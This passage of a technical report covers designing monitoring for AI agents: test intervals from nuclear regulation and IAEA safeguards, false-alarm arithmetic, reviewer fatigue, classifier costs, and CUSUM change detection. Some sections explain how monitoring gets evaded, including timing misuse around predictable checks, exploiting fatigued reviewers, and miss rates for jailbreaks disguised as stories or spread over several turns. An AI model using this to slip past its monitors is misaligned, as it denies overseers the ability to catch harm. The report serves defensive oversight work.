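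Less disruptive tests justify more frequent testing. When operators can interrupt a test to return the component to service, Lofgren and colleagues multiply τ by the chance that the interruption fails. With a 10% chance of failure, the best interval in the example falls to 141 hours, or about six days, and unavailability falls to 1.4%. An automatic shut-off for an AI agent is also standby equipment, so operators could use the same formula to estimate how often to test it.

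When the failure rate is uncertain, Lofgren and colleagues calculate the test interval at both ends of the plausible range. In one of their examples, the best estimate of the rate gives an interval of 1,633 hours. A rate three times lower gives 2,828 hours, and one about three times higher gives 894 hours. They suggest using either the shortest interval, to be safe, or the middle one, because unavailability would be at most 20% above the minimum even if the higher failure rate were correct. Both intervals are much shorter than a year, and either can be chosen without knowing the rate precisely.

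Tests can also do harm. *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks* (Kim, Martorell and colleagues, 1992) compares the risk that a test reveals with the risk that it creates by wearing out equipment or accidentally shutting down the reactor. An unplanned shutdown puts demands on the plant's safety systems, so a test can raise the chance of an accident. In an example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the best interval for testing the main steam isolation valves at one plant was about two months, and a slightly longer interval added little risk. Engineers had already recommended three months based on judgement alone.

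### Changing a test interval under US nuclear rules

US plants once had most of these test intervals written into their technical specifications, the operating rules attached to a plant's licence. A Federal Register notice (2009) describes a change that moves most of the intervals into a programme the plant's operator controls, while the required tests stay in the specifications. The operator follows a method set out in *Risk-Informed Technical Specifications Initiative 5b* (2007) by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry body.

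An operator may want to lengthen an interval because the test wears out equipment, exposes workers to radiation or can lead to mistakes. It may need to shorten one after failed tests. Under the method, the operator generally changes the interval one step at a time, for example from monthly to quarterly and then to twice a year, and calculates how each change would affect the risk of core damage. A single change must add less than one in a million per year to that risk, and all such changes together must add less than one in 100,000. If engineers can't tell how many past failures arose while the equipment was idle and how many from starting it up, they must assume that all arose while it was idle, which gives the highest estimate of the risk from a longer interval.

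A panel of plant specialists then weighs the calculation against the equipment's history, the manufacturer's advice and any benefit of the test itself, such as lubricating the bearings. The operator monitors performance after the change. It can extend the interval again only after at least three successful tests in a row if the current interval is six months or less, or at least two if the interval is longer.

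Three successful tests are weak evidence of reliability on their own. A component with a 20% chance of failing between tests would pass three in a row about half the time. The requirement can reveal a badly wrong risk estimate, but the safety of a longer interval depends mainly on that estimate.

The regulator checks some of this work itself. *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (NRC, 2026) requires NRC inspectors to examine 30 to 35 tests a year at most sites, counting both routine tests and those done after maintenance. Other NRC guidance suggests that inspectors include tests whose frequency the operator has changed. An AI company could do the same by letting its engineers adjust intervals within a fixed risk limit and having someone outside the team review a sample of the changes.

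### How nuclear inspectors set their intervals

The IAEA starts from a deadline instead of a cost. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary lists its detection goals and the conversion times behind them, meaning the time needed to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb:

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
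| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For metal, the detection goal is about three times the 7–10 day conversion time, so a state that removed plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the weapon parts before the inspectors returned. Conversion time excludes transporting the material and assembling the weapon, so the inspectors would have somewhat longer than that, but the glossary does not include an estimate of the extra time.

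The IAEA also decides in advance how likely an inspection should be to find a diversion. The 2001 glossary gives 90% as the "high" level and 20% as the "low" one, and the 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary adds a medium level of 50%. Inspectors use the chosen level to calculate how many items to measure:

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*))

Here *N* is the number of items in the store, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and *D* is the smallest number of items a state would have to tamper with to obtain the amount of concern. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. The IAEA considers 8 kg enough for a possible bomb, so *D* is four. Inspectors need to measure 88 containers for a 90% chance of picking at least one of those four, 32 for a 50% chance and 11 for a 20% chance. The real detection rate can be lower, because a measurement may fail to show that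 a container has been tampered with.

Repeated inspections with low coverage can still find a problem if the evidence lasts. Twelve independent inspections, each with a 20% chance of finding a permanent gap in the store, would have a 93% chance of finding it, although often long after the material had been made into a weapon.

False alarms add up in the same way. The 2001 glossary gives 5% or less as the usual chance that a statistical test wrongly shows material missing, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example. With twelve independent tests a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% at the 5% level and 11% at the 1% level. After each false alarm, inspectors must investigate a state that has done nothing wrong.

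The 2022 edition keeps the conversion times but drops the three fixed goals from its list of safeguards concepts. It defines detection time as the estimated time available to catch a particular step towards a weapon. The agency now plans inspections for each country based on its facilities, cooperation and other factors. This should direct effort to where detection time is shortest, but it makes the schedule depend more on the agency's judgement.

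### When the subject can anticipate the check

The cost formula assumes that problems start at random moments, but a thief can wait until the inspector has left.

Suppose an employee needs two hours to steal customer data with one of the company's agents, and a check during those two hours would catch him. The company can run at most four checks a day on average. It could check every six hours, check at one randomly chosen hour in each six-hour shift, or check each hour independently with a probability of one in six. The table shows the chance that a check falls within the two hours.

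| Timing of the checks | Fault that starts at a random time | Thief who knows the method | Thief who can also see past checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every six hours | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| A random hour in each shift | 33% | 31% | 0% |
| One chance in six every hour | 31% | 31% | 31% |

With the fixed schedule, the thief starts just after a check and has almost six hours. Picking a random hour in each shift works only if he cannot see the checks. If he can, he waits for a shift in which the check comes during the first four hours, which happens in two shifts out of three, and then knows he has at least two hours before the next check. With hourly random draws, a recent check gives him no information about the next one.

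If the thief gains $100,000 by finishing and loses $300,000 if caught, the theft earns him $100,000 under the fixed schedule but loses him about $22,000 on average under the hourly draws. A thief who does this calculation won't try. The company can deter him with a detection rate of 25%, which takes just over three random checks a day. To catch him with a fixed schedule, it would need twelve checks a day, one every two hours.

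That advantage depends on how much the thief has to lose. An anonymous attacker overseas who risks only $10,000 would go ahead unless the chance of detection exceeded 91%, which would take about 17 random checks a day. A fixed check every two hours would then be cheaper and would catch every attempt. Random timing is also slower to detect ordinary faults. The average wait for the next check is five and a half hours with the hourly draws, compared with three hours with a fixed check every six hours.

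A company that worries about both faults and thieves can keep a regular schedule and add random checks. The IAEA's rules similarly allow inspectors to make a portion of their routine inspections without notice, "as a supplementary measure". The 2022 glossary also describes short-notice inspections on random dates, which the agency developed for plants that make nuclear fuel. The plant's operator submits operating records in near real time, before knowing whether an inspection will follow, so inspectors can compare what they find with what the operator has already declared. An AI company can do the same by sending each session's log to storage that neither the agent nor its user can edit, and only then choosing at random which sessions to audit.

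## Estimating the false alarms before the monitor is switched on

Frequent checks and a high detection rate achieve little if there are too many alarms to review. Before installing a monitor, a company can estimate the number of alarms from the base rate, the detection rate and the false positive rate.

### One stage, then two

The company with a million agent sessions a day has ten harmful ones among them, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. Suppose it is considering a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. Each day, the monitor would flag nine of the ten harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision would be 9/10,009, or 0.09%. At ten minutes an alarm, checking them all would take 1,668 hours a day, which would require about 209 people on eight-hour shifts.

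The general formula, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*, is:

*precision* = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When false alarms far outnumber real ones, precision is close to *b* × *d* / *f*. Raising the detection rate to 100% would therefore lift precision only from 0.09% to 0.10%, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would lift it almost tenfold. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be 0.0009%, or nine false alarms per million sessions.

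Few monitors are that good on their own, which is another reason to have a second monitor check what the first one flags. (OpenAI monitors its own agents in stages too.) Suppose the second monitor keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones. The last row of the table adds a third monitor with the same error rates.

| Stages | Real alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision | Overall detection rate | Review hours per day |
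|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 90% | 1,668 |
| Two | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% | 81% | 18 |
| Three | 7.3 | 1 | 88% | 73% | 1.4 |

Each stage multiplies the odds that a flagged session is harmful by 90 (0.90/0.01). The second stage saves 1,650 hours of review a day and loses about one harmful session in ten.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

The 18 hours are realistic only if the second monitor clears 99% of the sessions that the first one wrongly flagged. Those sessions are not typical, because many will come from people such as security engineers, who attack their own servers to test them. The second monitor may well misjudge this work for the same reason the first did. If a fifth of the first monitor's false alarms come from such work and the second monitor flags all of it, about 2,080 false alarms remain instead of 100. Reviewing them takes 348 hours a day,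 and precision falls to 0.4%.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large this effect can be. When prompted to pick out requests for help with cyberattacks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts, but 14% of short, harmless security questions, such as how a well-known breach happened. A first monitor passes on mostly harder cases like these. If the second monitor also flagged 14% of the first monitor's false alarms, the company would need about 235 hours of review a day. The company should therefore measure the second monitor's false positive rate on the first monitor's false alarms, because the rate on ordinary traffic would be far too low.

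Shared misses do less damage in this design. If the second monitor misses only harmful sessions that the first also missed, the overall detection rate stays at 90% instead of falling to 81%. Shared misses matter more when a company averages the scores of two monitors, because each monitor then has to catch what the other misses.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) tested such averages at Anthropic on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The test combined an activation probe (a small classifier that uses little compute and reads a model's internal activity rather than its text) with a separate language model that reads the conversation. The two monitors' rankings of jailbreak attempts were less similar than those of two text-reading classifiers, and the average of their scores stopped more attacks than either alone. This is good evidence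 that the two kinds of monitor miss different attacks, but it doesn't show that they raise different false alarms, because the comparison used only attacks.

### Axelsson's argument and the replies to it

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI companies did. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examines programs that search a network's logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare the problem is.

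Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. With the same false positive rate and a detection rate of only 70%, 58% of the alarms would still be real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the site's one security officer would get 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of all alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit intrusion detection much more than misses do.

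He also recommended comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, according to the lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* (Beznosov, 2012). The company's single-stage monitor produces about 1,100 false alarms for every harmful session it catches, a figure that is much more informative to a manager than "1%". Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions would probably not increase as quickly. Similarly, if an AI company doubles its traffic by attracting honest customers, the base rate of harmful sessions and the monitor's precision both halve.

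Later writers mostly accept the arithmetic and try to change one of the numbers. A post from the publisher O'Reilly recommends better logs and more finely tuned detection rules, which lower the false positive rate. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) wants researchers to analyse false positives as closely as real detections. That could reduce false alarms quickly where a few causes produce most of them.

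*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond to alarms, because acting on every alarm costs too much and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. One simple way to wait would be to act only on the second alarm from the same account. If each harmless session has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, an honest customer with ten sessions a day has a 9.6% chance of at least one alarm that day but only a 0.4% chance of two or more. An attacker with ten harmful sessions would almost certainly raise at least two.

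But one customer's sessions resemble each other, so a security engineer who triggers one false alarm will probably trigger several. Waiting also lets an attacker complete one session, which may be all they need.

### What false alarms do to the people who check them

Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. Based on research into the control of power stations, paper mills and ships, he thought most operators would lose faith in a system long before half its alarms were false. The company's two-stage monitor creates a manageable 18 hours of work a day, but 92.5% of its alarms are false.

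Hospitals have more direct experience with false alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every bedside alarm for 31 days in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. The study covered all 461 patients treated in the units' 77 beds during that time. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, so a nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes. Four nurse researchers judged 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms, using the stored heart traces, blood pressure readings and patient records, and found that 88.8% were false. When two researchers judged the same alarm, they agreed 95% of the time.

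Even correct alarms often required no action from staff. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode automatically, Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Only 12 of those episodes lasted 30 seconds, the threshold for treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, so staff could not safely switch the alarm off. The lesson for an AI company is to count correct alarms separately from alarms that lead to action, since both use up review time.

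The false alarms also came from only a few patients. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the electrodes, produced 45% of all the alarms that the researchers judged. Another had a heart rate of 130 to 135 and a monitor set to sound above 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, so the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour, counting silent messages, for six days. A single customer with an unusual but legitimate use for an agent could fill a review queue in the same way, so it's worth sorting false alarms by account before changing the threshold for everyone.

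Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. They do cite the case of a patient who died in a US hospital after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators named alarm fatigue, the loss of sensitivity that comes from hearing too many alarms, as a contributing cause. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* summarises other hospital research, in which staff exposed to many false alarms responded less often or more slowly, or silenced the devices. According to the review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, answering alarms takes up 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time.

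HPOG's *Alarm handling* reports that operators at an Australian gas plant routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident. In September 1998, explosions at the plant killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks.

None of this evidence comes from people who review AI sessions. A reviewer working through a queue isn't interrupted by audible alarms, and may stay attentive longer than a nurse looking after two patients. But Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of professionals in security operations centres, whose work is much closer to AI monitoring, experience burnout.

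It seems safest to treat the reviewer as another stage with its own detection rate. If tired reviewers dismiss a third of the real alarms, the two-stage system's detection rate falls from 81% to 54%, and the drop won't appear in the monitor's statistics. Attackers can also exploit this fatigue. Axelsson repeats the old advice that burglars should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

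### How many alarms one person can handle

Process industries have put a number on this. The best-known sources are EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects their limits for a single operator's console. The first limit in the table applies in normal running, and the next two apply when something upsets the plant:

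| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per ten minutes, on average | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood (over ten alarms in ten minutes) | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent ones | under 1% | over 5% |

The target of one alarm per ten minutes rests on an estimate of the work involved. An operator needs about ten minutes to understand an alarm, correct the problem and see the plant recover before taking on the next one. In an eight-hour shift, that makes 48 alarms. (The figures come from the 2016 standard and the guide's third edition; EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is a newer, fourth edition.)

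The limits need some adjustment for AI monitoring, because a reviewer may have no other duties, whereas a plant operator also has to run the plant. The IChemE Safety Centre itself advises other industries to recalibrate them. More importantly, the guidance defines an alarm as a problem that requires the operator to act, so its limits concern how many real problems a person can deal with. They are little help in predicting how long someone will stay careful when 92 of every 100 alarms are false. A company therefore needs both a limit on the total number of alarms and a minimum precision.

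### Error rates and costs of current misuse classifiers

The first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers checked users' prompts and the model's answers separately, and added about 23% to computing costs. It raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). That is about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

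The system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 starts with an activation probe. The probe scores Claude's answer as Claude writes it, and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a small language model that reads the whole exchange. The final score combines those of both monitors, with slightly more weight on the probe. The table compares the system with three earlier designs. Testers tried to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counts as a serious weakness if it got useful answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

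| Design | Relative computing cost | Live queries refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

If the first stage uses *c*₁ of compute per query, the second uses *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *e* of the traffic, the average compute per query is *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂. In the third design, the small classifier used a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of the traffic, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the larger one's compute. A probe needs almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activity it reads, which leaves only the 5.5% for the second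 stage. Dividing 0.43 by 0.055 gives the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The improvement in errors is less certain. The paper contrasts the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but its own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and two of the designs in the table refused less than the newest one. The single weakness found is also little evidence that the system is harder to break. If the probe-based system were as vulnerable as the third design, testers making 198,000 attempts would still find one weakness or none about half the time. The reduction in cost is large and clear, and the safest reading of the other results is that the system did not get worse.

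Even a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 500 refusals a day for the company with a million sessions, if each session counts as one query. At most ten of those refused sessions would be harmful, so at least 98% of the refusals would be mistaken. That may be acceptable, since a wrongly refused customer can rephrase the question and no reviewer is needed. Having a person check every refusal would take 83 hours a day.

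Cyberattacks are a harder case, because so many harmless requests resemble them. Kramár and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, compared several probes with language models as monitors of the prompts that users send to Gemini. These are some of the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and for the probe that they selected for further experiments:

| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
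| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Short, harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Harmless security conversations wrongly flagged | 19.7% | 11.5% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks built up over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |

Each monitor's false positive rate depends on the mix of traffic, so the company has to calculate its own. If 2% of its harmless sessions were security work, Gemini 2.5 Flash would wrongly flag 0.98 × 0.3% + 0.02 × 14.1%, or about 0.58%, of all harmless sessions. Nearly half of these false alarms would come from that 2% of sessions. At a security firm where security work made up half of the harmless sessions, the same monitor would wrongly flag 7.2% of them.

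The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the probe for clear cases and the language model for doubtful ones. One such combination had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, although the margins of error for most of the combinations overlap. Unlike in Anthropic's design, the language model doesn't receive the cases in which the probe is confident, so it can't correct false alarms among them.

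The "overall error" here depends on a judgement about which mistakes matter most. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5 and false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2. They chose these weights because attacks are very rare and they wanted to flag almost no ordinary users. A company that supplies security firms would presumably give false alarms on harmless security questions a higher weight, and might then prefer a different monitor.

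### Working back from review capacity

Starting from the number of alarms that staff can check avoids most surprises. Suppose the company has four reviewers who can each spend six hours a day checking alarms. If each alarm takes ten minutes, they can check 144 a day. The company keeps about 30% of that capacity free for busy days and slow cases, which leaves room for about 100 false alarms a day. With a million harmless sessions a day, the highest false positive rate the reviewers can handle is therefore about 0.01%.

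The company then sets the threshold to produce that rate and checks the resulting detection rate. The table shows the results for the single-stage monitor from the start of this section, assuming that scores for harmless and harmful sessions both follow normal curves with the same spread. Real scores often don't, so a designer should replace these detection rates with measured ones.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Detection rate | Precision | Review hours per day |
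|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 90% | 0.09% | 1,668 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 70% | 0.7% | 168 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 46% | 4.4% | 17 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 26% | 20% | 2 |

With four reviewers, this monitor would catch fewer than half of the harmful sessions. The two-stage system produces the same 100 false alarms and catches 81%, as long as its stages make different mistakes. Adding a second monitor that uses new information therefore helps much more than setting a stricter threshold on the first.

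Anthropic's researchers also set the limit first, but they limit refusals rather than review hours. For the 2025 system, they searched for the thresholds that stopped the most jailbreaks while raising the false positive rate by no more than 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of multi-turn conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their classifiers to a refusal rate of 0.1% on the same collection, then compared how well the classifiers withstood attacks.

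A small test set cannot confirm a false alarm rate as low as 0.01%. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless sessions, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms a day. It's better to run the monitor on live traffic without acting on its results, as Cunningham and colleagues did for a month. Harmful sessions are so rare that nearly every alarm in the trial is false, so one day would be enough for the company to estimate the false alarm rate to within about 20%.

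The detection rate is harder to estimate. If the monitor catches 81 of 100 known harmful sessions, the true rate is probably between 72% and 88%, and that range applies only to the kinds of harm the company already knows about.

This procedure arguably works in the wrong order. Srikumar and Nguyen want risk, rather than budgets, to determine what is monitored, and they compare current practice to a hospital that chooses which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. They do not discuss how many reviewers to hire, but a company could apply their argument by deciding how much harm it can accept and then hiring enough reviewers to stay within that limit.

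The company can use the same table to decide how many reviewers to hire. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, raising the false positive rate from 0.01% to 0.1% costs about $9,000 a day and catches 2.4 more harmful sessions, or $3,700 per session. Raising it again to 1% costs about $45,000 for each additional session caught. If the average harmful session does $20,000 of damage, the company should hire about 20 more full-time reviewers and keep the rate at 0.1%. If it does $1 million of damage, even the 1,668 hours of review a day needed at 1% would be worth paying for, although a second automated stage would achieve nearly as much for far less money.

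If the company lowered the threshold without hiring more reviewers, it would find fewer harmful sessions. At 0.1%, the monitor would flag seven harmful sessions a day among about 1,000 alarms. Four reviewers checking 144 of those alarms at random would find about one of the seven, compared with four or five at the stricter threshold. A company that cannot afford enough reviewers for its risks has to reduce the risks themselves, for example by removing the agents' most dangerous permissions until it can.

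## Setting an alarm threshold for a continuous stream of data

The alarms discussed so far each concerned a single session. A company can also track a measure of all its traffic, such as the daily rate of flagged actions, to detect changes too small to notice in any one session. Because the data arrive continuously, the company has to decide every day whether the latest figures differ from the usual ones by more than chance would explain.

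Suppose the company's monitor flags 20 of every 10,000 actions on an average day. The daily figure has a standard deviation of 2, so it lies between 18 and 22 on about two days in three. An update then makes the agents slightly careless, and the average rises to 22, a shift of one standard deviation. If nearly all of the usual 20 flags are false and the two extra ones are real, harmful actions have become many times more common. But a daily figure of 22 was not unusual before the update, so one such day is only weak evidence that the average has risen.

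### The Shewhart chart

The Shewhart chart, which Walter Shewhart devised for factories, raises an alarm when a single observation is too far from the average, usually by more than three standard deviations. Here, that means an observation below 14 or above 26. The lower limit is useful too, because a sudden drop in flags may mean the monitor has broken.

If the daily figures are independent and normally distributed, an ordinary day has a 0.27% chance of crossing a limit. The average run length (the average number of observations before an alarm) is 1/0.0027, or about 370 days. After the update, the upper limit is only two standard deviations above the new average, so the chance of an alarm rises to 2.3% a day and the first alarm comes after about 44 days on average.

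Actual waits vary a lot around these averages. The company has an 8% chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days, and a 10% chance of still having no alarm 100 days after the update.

The chart is slow to detect a change because it uses only one day's data at a time. If nothing has changed, the chance of five days in a row at 23 or above is about one in 750,000, yet five days at 23 would not raise an alarm.

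### The cumulative sum

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page introduced a rule that adds up the evidence from day to day, known as the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It first converts each observation into a number of standard deviations above or below the average, *z*, and then updates two running sums:

*U* = max(0, previous *U* + *z* − *k*)

*L* = max(0, previous *L* − *z* − *k*)

The upper sum *U* grows when the figures are high, and the lower sum *L* grows when they are low. The company chooses *k*, the allowance it subtracts each day, and raises an alarm when either sum exceeds the threshold *h*. The table shows ten days of the example with *k* = 0.5. The update takes effect on day 4.

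| Day | Flags per 10,000 actions | *z* | *U* | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 18.2 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 22.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 21.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 6 | 20.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 7 | 23.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 8 | 22.2 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 9 | 23.0 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 22.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 0 |

On day 4, *U* starts from zero, gains 1.4 and loses 0.5, which leaves 0.9. The value on day 6 is close to normal, so *U* falls slightly. On day 10, *U* reaches 4.7, which raises an alarm if *h* is 4 but not yet if *h* is 5. No single day's value comes near the Shewhart limit of 26.

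Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, sets the allowance *k* at half the shift one wants to detect, here half a standard deviation. That puts the dividing line at 21 flags, halfway between the old average and the new one. *U* rises on days above 21, which are more likely if the change has happened, and falls on days below 21, which are more likely if it hasn't. Keeping *U* from falling below zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a negative balance that a later problem would first have to cancel out.

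The sums also help to find the cause. The change most likely began the day after *U* was last zero, which correctly gives day 4. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online statistics textbook, estimates the new average as the old average plus *k* standard deviations plus the sum divided by the number of days it has been above zero, with both additions converted to flags. Here that is 20 + 1 + 2 × 4.7/7, or 22.3. The engineers can then look for something that changed on day 4 and raised the rate by about a tenth.

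### How the rules compare

The textbook chapter and the statistical software company SAS both publish average run lengths for the CUSUM, and their tables agree where they overlap. All the CUSUMs below are two-sided, with *k* = 0.5. The run lengths in the first column should be long and those in the other columns short.

| Rule | No change | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
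| Shewhart chart, limits at 3 | 370 | 155 | 44 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, *h* = 4 | 168 | 27 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| CUSUM, *h* = 5 | 465 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| CUSUM, *h* = 5, with a head start | 430 | 29 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

(Shifts and limits are in standard deviations.)

With *h* = 5, the CUSUM detects the careless agents in about ten days instead of 44 and raises fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart. Lowering *h* to 4 shortens detection by another two days but makes false alarms almost three times as frequent.

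The head start means setting both sums to *h*/2 instead of zero when monitoring begins. It makes sense after the company has installed an update or tried to fix a problem, because a shift is then especially likely to be present from the first day. It cuts the average delay from 10.4 to 6.4 days and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent.

The Shewhart chart is still slightly faster than the CUSUM for shifts of three standard deviations or more. It catches a shift of five on the first day 98% of the time, whereas the CUSUM takes 1.7 days on average. Statisticians therefore often run both. A Shewhart chart with limits at 3 and a CUSUM with *h* = 5 could together cause a false alarm about every 206 days. Widening the Shewhart limits to 3.5 lengthens the gap between false alarms to about 380 days, and the chart still catches 93% of shifts of five on the first day.

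A company rarely tracks just one measure. For a two-sided CUSUM with *k* = 0.5, an approximation that Bourazas gives for one-sided charts implies that the average time between false alarms is about

e^*b* − *b* − 1, where *b* = *h* + 1.166.

For *h* = 5 this gives 469 days, close to the published 465. Suppose the company tracks 20 measures and wants one false alarm a year across all of them. Each measure may then cause one every 20 years, or 7,300 days, which requires an *h* of about 7.7. Each measure then causes false alarms one-sixteenth as often as at *h* = 5, and detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes about 16 days, only about 50% longer.

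If the stream never ends, a false alarm will eventually occur at any value of *h*, unlike in tests that cap the total chance of a false alarm.

### When looking more often makes detection worse

In this example, the Shewhart chart works better with weekly checks than with daily ones. Suppose the company averages seven days of data and sets the limits at three standard deviations of the weekly average. Averaging reduces the noise by a factor of √7, so the same shift amounts to 2.65 standard deviations. Each week after the update has a 36% chance of raising an alarm, and detection takes an average of 2.8 weeks, or 19 days. False alarms occur about once every 370 weeks, or seven years.

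The 19-day figure applies when the shift begins at the start of a week. If the shift begins midweek, the first average mixes normal and shifted days, and detection takes up to 22 days.

Each hourly figure is about five times as noisy as the daily one. The table compares the choices, assuming that noise is independent across hours and days.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the shift |
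|---|---|---|
| Hourly looks, limits at 3 | 15 days | 13 days |
| Hourly looks, limits at 3.86 | 1 year | 276 days |
| Daily looks, limits at 3 | 1 year | 44 days |
| Weekly looks, limits at 3 | 7 years | 19 days |
| Daily CUSUM, *h* = 6.7 | 7 years | 14 days |

The hourly chart in the first row takes 13 days to raise an alarm when the problem is present, but it also raises one about every 15 days when nothing is wrong, so the engineers learn almost nothing from an alarm. Once the company widens the limits enough to get one false alarm a year, detection takes nine months.

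A rule with no memory uses only the data from the current check, so checking more often leaves it less evidence each time. The CUSUM avoids this by accumulating evidence across checks. With the same seven years between false alarms, it detects the shift about five days sooner than the weekly chart. Weekly averaging also delays the detection of large problems. If an update made the agents dangerous overnight, the daily chart would probably raise an alarm the next day, while the weekly chart would not raise one until the end of the week.

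### How fast detection can be

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, studied the fastest possible detection for a given frequency of false alarms. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, report that much of Lorden's early work on such changes came out of collaborations with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs spacecraft for NASA. Lorden judged each rule by its worst case, in which the change comes at the least favourable moment and after the least favourable data. In symbols, the smallest achievable delay is approximately

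*delay* ≈ ln(γ) / *I*

where γ is the average number of observations between false alarms and *I* is the information in each observation. In words, the least possible delay grows like the logarithm of the time between false alarms, divided by the information per observation. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) credits Lorden with showing that the CUSUM comes as close to this limit as any rule can when false alarms become very rare.

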